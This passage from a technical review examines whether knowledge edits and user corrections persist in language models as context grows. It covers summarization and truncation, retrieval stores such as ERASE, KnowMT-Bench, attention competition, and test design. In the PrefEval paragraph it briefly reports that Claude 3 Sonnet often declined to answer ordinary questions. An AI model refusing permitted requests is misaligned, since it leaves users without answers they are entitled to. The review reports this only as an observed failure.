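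### Overriding what the model learned in training

Fu and colleagues tested whether models rely more on their weights as the text gets longer. They used a dataset of people and works that share a name. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they chose 300 questions each that the model always answered the same way without any context. They then inserted a passage that either supported this answer or gave a different one, and surrounded it with increasing amounts of irrelevant text.

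Both models gave the passage's answer less often when it conflicted with their built-in knowledge. The gap widened as the text grew, to as much as 10 points on Llama. When there was a conflict, the share of answers that came from built-in knowledge also rose with length. Fu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on built-in knowledge in long texts.

However, models that overlook the passage more often in longer texts would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model follows the passage whenever it finds it, but misses it 10% of the time and answers from its weights instead. It would score 100% when the passage agrees with its weights, because both give the same answer, but 90% when they conflict. The 10-point gap would come entirely from failures to find the passage.

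The paper's retrieval test makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since both models found an inserted fact at least 98% of the time. But a stray remark about someone's favourite thing may be easier to notice than an encyclopedia entry. A better check would be to ask the model a second question about the same passage, one it cannot answer from its weights, and count only the cases in which it answers that question correctly.

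The conflicting passages are also not corrections. Without the passage, Mistral identifies Wang Nan as a table tennis player, while the passage describes a speed skater, another real person with the same name. A model that answers "table tennis player" may therefore have processed the passage but interpreted the question as being about the more famous Wang Nan. A user who says that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome leaves no such ambiguity. Fu and colleagues also counted only answers that matched one of the two sources, so the results don't show how often longer texts led to a third answer.

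Making a model rely more on the text can also cause errors. Fu and colleagues tried STRING, which adjusts how a model represents the positions of distant words so that it uses them better. It improved answers that depended on the text. But when the text was irrelevant and the model could already answer correctly without it, STRING made the model more likely to take a wrong answer from the text. With an in-context edit, the model would use the correction better but might make more errors on unrelated questions.

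### When the conversation no longer fits

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches the limit, the software around the model has to summarize the earlier messages or cut them. If that removes a correction, the model can no longer use it.

Zahn and Chana had Claude summarize 2,000 of their drug measurements, reducing 111,000 characters to about 3,000. They then asked it for 20 randomly chosen measurements. It gave 8 correctly, and for the other 12, it responded that the information was unavailable.

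Even the 40% that survived is hard to explain. The original facts took about 55 characters each, so a 3,000-character summary has room for about 54 of them, or 3%. If it shortened each fact to a dozen characters, it could hold 250, or one in eight. A random sample should then have contained two or three surviving facts at most, unless the values followed a pattern that the summary could state briefly. The loss for unrelated facts at this level of compression is therefore probably much greater than 60%.

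The model gave no wrong answers about the compounds, but this may not hold for corrections. The compounds were invented, so the model had no other value to give. If it lost the sentence about Rome, it would still have Paris in its weights and no sign that anything was missing.

In another experiment, closer to this situation, Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual decisions about a software project, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in an 88-turn conversation. They then repeatedly had the conversation summarized and continued the work. After one round, 91% of the decisions survived, after two rounds 62%, and after three 46%. When a decision was lost, the model went on confidently with a more usual choice. That resembles reversion, because the model replaced what the user had said with common practice learned in training. Each round also made the summary shorter relative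 to the original, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repeated summarizing from the effect of summary length.

Cutting the oldest messages causes a different error. A summary might keep Milan and leave out Rome, but cutting removes the message about Milan first, so the outdated value can't outlast the correction. Cutting eventually removes both messages, though, and can remove much else. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the latest 20,000 bytes (perhaps 5,000 tokens) of each LongMemEval history, accuracy on the 78 questions was 23.1%.

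### Repeating or retrieving the correction

The simplest remedy is to restate the correction just before the question, but someone has to know that the question depends on it. Repeating every correction before every question would lengthen the prompt and add irrelevant facts.

PrefEval's reminder avoids this problem because it is the same for every question. But with reminders and similar prompts, models sometimes made up preferences, and Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer, as if it lacked information about the user. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B to follow preferences without a reminder. Training with ten unrelated turns between the preference and the question helped in conversations of up to 70 turns, on topics not in the training data. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, but one round of training is enough for all users.

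A system can also keep corrections outside the conversation and retrieve them when needed. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) proposes selective contextual reasoning, in which a search program finds the stored facts closest to the question. If the model judges them relevant, it answers with them in the prompt, and otherwise it answers from its weights alone. The paper reports balanced results on the four short tests with up to 100 edits, whereas none of ten editing methods did well on all four. The correction no longer has to stay within the model's context window, but both the search and the relevance check have to succeed. If either misses the link between an airport and the tower's location, the model answers as if the correction didn't exist, much as SERAC does when its classifier fails.

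Corrections are also hard to search for because they look like the statements they replace. "The tower is in Milan" and "The tower is in Rome" differ by one word. Zahn and Chana tested a standard search method on groups of documents that were nearly identical except for a value, and it ranked the right document first only 20% of the time. Their own system avoids the problem by storing each fact under its subject and relation, like an entry in a database. It answered every question about a single fact, but those questions named the subject and relation, and the facts were already in that form. On questions that required combining facts, it scored 78.9%.

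Ordinary conversation is harder to store in this way. When Qin and Lu built a similar store from the LongMemEval histories and answered from it alone, accuracy was 52.6% and 33.3% of answers were outdated. The program that extracted the facts missed many that users mentioned in passing. It also filed the same fact under different names, such as "5K PB" and "personal best over 5 km", so a new value didn't replace the old one. Using a larger model for extraction raised accuracy to 61.5% and lowered the outdated rate to 20.4%. Retrieving the original turns instead gave higher accuracy (69.2%) but a slightly higher outdated rate (23.6%).

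### Replacing outdated entries

*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ERASE, which updates its store of facts whenever new text arrives. ERASE finds the stored facts most similar to the new text and asks a language model whether the text supports each one, leaves it unaffected or makes it false. It rewrites the false facts or marks them as outdated, then adds new facts from the text. For example, after an article about the death of Queen Elizabeth II, it can change the stored fact about Scotland's head of state to name King Charles III.

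Li and colleagues tested this on artificial conversations of about 11,000 tokens in which facts about the speakers changed. These are the accuracies for Mixtral 8x7B, sorted by how often the fact had changed:

| Method | Never | Once | Twice or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving passages | 86.0% | 56.7% | 50.9% |
| Retrieving separate facts | 82.7% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| ERASE | 82.0% | 59.1% | 57.9% |
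| Whole conversation in the prompt | 88.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% |

ERASE did better than ordinary retrieval on facts that had changed and slightly worse on facts that had not. Most of that loss came from splitting the text into separate facts, since retrieving those facts without updating them caused nearly the same loss. When the conversation fit in the prompt, reading all of it worked much better than any kind of retrieval. Even then, accuracy was 17 points lower on facts that had changed once than on unchanged facts.

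ERASE did poorly when the new text only implied a change. For instance, when a speaker takes a job at another company, their list of coworkers changes too. On questions like these, ERASE scored 20.1% after one update, compared with 43.2% for the whole conversation. The search often missed some of the facts that needed changing, and the model sometimes failed to infer why they should change.

Updating the store also takes computation before any question is asked. Reading the whole conversation takes about 7,300 tokens per question, whereas ERASE uses about 1,700 per question plus 42,000 for updating, so it saves tokens only after seven or eight questions. Li and colleagues give 42,000 as the number of tokens for each part of a conversation, but their totals of 102 million and 28 million tokens are consistent with that figure only if it covers the whole conversation.

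Removing old values creates new errors when a later statement is not a correction. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a user who moves from Delhi to Mumbai and later says, "I stay in Delhi when visiting family." That should not replace Mumbai as the user's home. Removal can also cause errors on questions about totals. If a user mentions one film after another, each mention can look like an update of the last, and a system that drops the earlier ones can no longer count them. When Qin and Lu applied P-Mem's dropping rule to all 500 LongMemEval questions, accuracy on questions that combine several facts fell from 29.3% to 15.2%, and overall accuracy fell from 52.6% to 45.6%. Adding a step to decide when to apply the rule kept overall accuracy at 51.8% but removed fewer outdated answers.

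Deleting the old value also makes a mistaken update impossible to undo. If the novelist says that moving the tower to Rome was an error and asks to go back to the earlier city, a store that has overwritten Milan can't recover it. Qin and Lu simulated such retractions in 140 cases. P-Mem, which marks old values as replaced but keeps them, restored the right value whenever it had recorded the mistaken update. When set to delete old values, the same system never restored the right one.

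### Using fewer examples

Some in-context edits are longer than one sentence. IKE, for instance, includes worked examples that repeat or reword the new fact or show unrelated facts staying the same. In *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small program to choose how many of the examples about unrelated facts to include. The program receives a reward when the model gives the new answer, and it stops adding examples when they no longer seem useful.

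On Llama 3.1 8B, edit success rose from 76% with IKE to 89%, and the time per edit fell from 6.5 to 3.8 seconds. But the share of unrelated facts that stayed correct fell from 76% to 66%, and on Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 78% to 70%. This contradicts the paper's claim that the method preserves accuracy on unrelated questions. The reward may explain the drop, because it depends only on whether the edit succeeds, so the program isn't rewarded for keeping the examples that protect other facts. The test used short prompts with no earlier conversation, so it's unknown whether fewer examples would help a model use a correction from forty messages earlier.

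## Telling the loss of an edit from the general effect of length

Even unedited models can answer less accurately after a long document or many turns of conversation. If an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome less often after ten pages of text, the edit may be fragile, or the model may have become worse at recalling facts in general. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher also needs to measure how much the same text reduces recall of unedited facts.

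### What several turns do to an unedited model

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 801 questions about medicine, finance and law. Each model answers every question twice, once without any earlier conversation and once at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. In one conversation, the user asks how vehicle tax has changed in the United Kingdom, then what the current rules are, and finally which two extra documents a driver needs in Northern Ireland. The model's own earlier replies stay in the conversation, including any mistakes. Other models then split the final answer into statements and compare it with a reference answer.

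The overall score, F1, combines the share of reference facts that the answer contains with the share of its statements that the reference supports. It was lower in conversation for 12 of 13 models, and the drop was statistically significant for nine. These are the percentages for five of them, alone and then in conversation:

| Model | F1 | Reference facts stated | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
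| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 → 19.5 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 21.0 → 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.3 → 20.3 | 43.5 → 44.3 | 22.9 → 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9 → 17.7 | 34.3 → 36.3 | 20.9 → 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0 → 28.1 | 41.9 → 42.6 | 32.2 → 29.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2 → 27.9 | 57.4 → 55.4 | 24.3 → 24.1 |

Eight of the 13 models stated slightly more of the reference facts in conversation. F1 fell mainly because the answers contained more statements that the reference doesn't support, and these count against a model even if they are true.

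The size of the general effect of length therefore depends on how a test scores replies. If it only checks whether "Rome" appears, a few turns should lower the score only slightly by themselves, so a large drop would suggest that the edit is being lost. If it scores the whole reply, some decline is likely with or without an edit.

The share of reference facts that the answer contradicted also rose for 12 of the 13 models, typically by about one percentage point. This is the closest the study comes to measuring reversion. A general effect of this size is too small to explain the 38% reversion rate in Ma and colleagues' live conversations, although GPT-4's steering might explain some of that rate.

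In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the content of the conversation mattered more than its length. When they varied how much of the earlier conversation Qwen2.5 7B could see, longer histories made its answers wordier but only slightly less factual. On 100 finance questions, they replaced its earlier replies with correct ones written by hand, and its final answers were better than when it saw only the question. They also took 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well and changed only the turn before each one. Errors about the topic of the question did more harm than unrelated errors or unrelated true statements.

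An edited model and an unedited copy are harder to compare when each writes its own replies, because those replies become part of the context for later questions. If the edited model writes a confused paragraph about the Eiffel Tower, a later question about the tower follows that error. The unedited copy would probably write a better paragraph and so answer from a cleaner history. Letting each model write its own replies therefore measures the total effect of the edit, including the errors it causes in earlier replies, while giving both models the same prewritten replies measures only whether the edit persists after that text.

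The chat format has an effect of its own. When Chen and colleagues joined the earlier turns and the final question into one long prompt, the factual score rose above even the score for the question alone, but contradictions also became more common. Chen and colleagues suggest that the turn-by-turn format makes models more cautious. If an edit does worse in a conversation than after a document, the format could be responsible. Testing unedited facts in both formats would show how much it contributes.

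### Length and competing text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effect of content from that of length by changing the text around a target sentence while keeping the length of the text and the sentence's position the same. In each test, the model reads a long text containing a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and must then give the code. The surrounding text is either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made of sentences in the same form, some of which give the river a different code.

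Qwen2.5 1.5B was 96% to 100% accurate with neutral text, even at 32,000 tokens, but only 11% to 21% accurate with competing sentences from 8,000 tokens upwards. Most of the drop in accuracy came from rival codes for the same thing. The five models in the study, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer, scored 97% to 100% on texts of up to 2,048 tokens with no rival code, and 25% to 52% with at least one.

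The low scores partly reflect a flaw in the task. Nothing in the text marks 4821 as the right code, so with one rival even a perfect reader would have to guess, and would be right half the time. With n rivals, the chance is 1/(n + 1), and the 32,000-token texts contained about 50 rivals on average. This flaw doesn't affect the finding that neutral text did almost no harm, because those questions had one clear answer.

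Liu's explanation is that the texts compete for attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If the model gives the hidden sentence a score s\* and every other token j a score s_j, the sentence's share of the attention is

$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

For example, if s\* is 8, the numerator is about 2,981. A thousand unrelated tokens with a score of 0 add 1,000 to the denominator and reduce the share from 100% to 75%. A single rival that also scores 8 would instead reduce it to 50%. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 35%, then rose steeply. Neutral text might therefore start to do harm at some greater length, which a test at only one distance could miss.

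The result applies most directly to in-context edits, since a correction is also a sentence that the model has to find in the text. A weight edit adds no such sentence. It competes with the original answer, which is still in the weights, and text about the subject can strengthen that answer. The experiments on long documents fit this account, because 512 tokens of random text harmed ROME's edits much less than 300 words about the edited subject did.

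Liu also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that models answer mostly from their weights. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.1% without filler and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text. The same amount of blank space lowered its score to 36.0%. With filler that was hidden from the model's attention but still took up positions in the text, it scored 53.9%. Du and colleagues had used such hidden filler to argue that length alone hurts performance. But in the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered the score by 46 points, while the same filler did no harm when visible. A test of edits should therefore use ordinary, visible text.

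Fu and colleagues also found that similar content hurts performance more than length does. On their questions that identify a writer only by a book, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 93% to 67% as the number of similar sentences about other writers rose from zero to three, with the range of text lengths held the same. When the text was entirely irrelevant and the models already knew the answer, they gave that answer more often as the text grew.

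Other results suggest that irrelevant text can do much more harm. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Cheng and others in which six models failed to use an answer they had learned in over 60% of cases when given a passage, whether or not the passage was relevant. *RPMem* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 79.5% on PERMA, a test built on users' past sessions, with no history, 64.9% with the full history, and 83.8% with only the relevant part. That comparison doesn't separate the length of the irrelevant sessions from their content. Because these estimates differ so widely, a study of edits has to measure its baseline with its own model, text and questions.

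### Subtracting the general effect

To isolate the edit, a researcher can compare edited facts with facts that nobody edited but that the model knew equally well. Let E₀ and E_d be the percentages of edited facts that the model gets right in a short prompt and at distance d, and let U₀ and U_d be the same percentages for the matched facts. The loss specific to the edits is

$$L(d)=(E_0-E_d)-(U_0-U_d)$$

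In an invented example, accuracy after a long text falls from 95% to 70% on the edited facts and from 95% to 85% on the matched facts. The general effect of length probably accounts for 10 of the 25 points lost on the edited facts, which leaves 15 specific to the edits. With 100 facts in each group, and assuming no fact goes from wrong to right after the text, the 95% interval for that difference is about 5 to 25 points. A study of this size could show that edits are more fragile than other facts, but it could give only a rough estimate of how much more.

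Subtracting points works only if both groups start at about the same level. Suppose the edited facts fall from 60% to 45% and the matched facts from 96% to 72%. Each group loses a quarter of its correct answers, but L is −9, which makes the edits look more robust than they are. Comparing retention rates avoids this error.

"Equally well" also has two possible meanings: equal accuracy alone, or equal accuracy and equal answer probabilities. If the facts are matched only on accuracy, some edits may have passed the short test by such a narrow margin that any disturbance makes them fail. Matching the answer probabilities as well removes that difference, so the comparison shows whether edits are fragile for some other reason. Both comparisons are useful, but they can give different results for the same edits.

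The preceding text also has to be equally unfavourable to both groups. A page about the Eiffel Tower points to Paris, which works against an edit that moves the tower to Rome. If the comparison question asks for the Colosseum's location, which was not edited, a page about the Colosseum helps the model answer correctly. That question could instead follow a page that points to a wrong city, such as one about the monuments of Athens, or both questions could follow unrelated filler.

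### When editing affects facts that nobody edited

The subtraction also assumes that editing doesn't change how the model handles the matched facts. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found that it can. Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5 7B and then tested 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the model had known confidently before. Each question q came with a passage c. The passage either agreed with the model's own answer or gave a different one, which it presented as a real update, a plain claim or a claim with unsupported authority. The score for each case was

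$$M(q,c)=\log P(\text{other answer}\mid q,c)-\log P(\text{own answer}\mid q,c)$$

so a positive M means that the model favours the other answer. Before editing, M varied widely from fact to fact. After editing, its spread on plain false claims shrank by 36% with a mild form of LoRA and by 38% with MEMIT. The size of M also became a worse guide to whether the model had chosen correctly. To measure this, Anand sorted the choices from most to least confident, calculated the error rate as more of them were included, and took the area under that curve. A larger area means more errors among the confident choices.

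Several controls tested whether general damage could explain the change. Running the whole procedure without any edits changed nothing. Anand also added random noise to the same layers, both at the size of the real edits and at five levels of severity. The table includes perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text:

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Increase in area |
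|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Noise the size of the edits | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Most severe noise | 37.3% | 26.0 | 0.088 |
| LoRA, mild settings | 62.8% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 | 0.102 |

MEMIT is the clearer case because it did little damage by either general measure but still increased the area more than the most severe noise did. With LoRA, MMLU stayed the same but perplexity tripled. Noise that raised perplexity nearly as much increased the area by 0.088, compared with 0.107 for LoRA, so general damage may explain more of the LoRA result than one would expect from MMLU alone. Another control used the same edits with the answers shuffled among the facts. At 1,000 edits this ruined the model, so it can't show whether the effect depends on the content of the edits.

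Anand also gave the models three documents with every question, one correct, one outdated and one misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after editing with MEMIT and 47.1% with LoRA. Few real searches would return such a difficult set, but the drop shows that the effect also occurs outside comparisons of two probabilities.

LoRA shifted the model towards its own answers (the median M, measured towards the passage's answer, fell by 8.5), while MEMIT shifted it slightly towards the passage's answers (the median M rose by 1.7). Random damage of similar severity reproduced most of MEMIT's shift. A LoRA edit might therefore appear to persist after a long document because the model now makes less use of any document, and a MEMIT edit might fail more often because the model now responds more to hints in the text.

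An unedited copy of the model can reveal such changes. Suppose that in the invented example, the copy's accuracy on the matched facts falls only from 95% to 91%:

| Facts | Model | Short prompt | After long text | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Edited | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Matched | Edited | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Matched | Unedited copy | 95% | 91% | 4 points |

Of the 25 points, 4 come from the general effect of the text, 6 from a change that editing made in how the model handles other facts, and 15 from the weakness of the edited facts themselves. The second figure should be close to zero when a researcher makes one edit at a time, as Ma and colleagues did. It could be substantial in the experiments by Dai and colleagues, who made 200 edits, and Park and colleagues, who made 1,000.

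### What a sound test would include

A test of persistence should first check edits on the short prompt and then follow those that succeed, so that it can report a retention rate. Ma and colleagues' live conversations do this, and their document tests on CounterFact come close. LEME doesn't follow individual edits in this way.

The related text and the unrelated filler should be equally long and tested separately. Ma and colleagues never tested the unrelated passage alone. Park and colleagues came closer to this design by comparing a sentence that hinted at the original answer with random sentences, but only over very short distances.

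Tests need to cover several distances because a loss may level off early or begin suddenly. Dai and colleagues' experiment and the test of preference edits both vary the distance, but they stop at 200 tokens and ten turns, respectively.

Reversions and third answers need to be counted separately, and Ma and colleagues report these counts most fully among these studies. The counts should also reflect whether the model knew the original answer. Even with instructions and worked examples in the prompt, the unedited Llama 2 7B gave the original answer for only 57.0% of the CounterFact facts. For 43.3% of the zsRE facts, it assigned the new answer at least as high a probability as the original. A low reversion rate on such facts doesn't show that an edit has suppressed the original answer, because the model may have had little tendency to give that answer before the edit.

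Finally, an unedited copy of the model should answer questions about the matched facts after the same text. LEME includes articles written by an unedited model, and the document-updating test includes unedited rewrites, but neither compares edited facts with matched facts as the distance grows. Ma and colleagues measured the unedited model's knowledge only in short prompts. Studies that make many edits should also test the model's general ability. In Anand's experiments, three of five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while success on the edited facts stayed at 100%.
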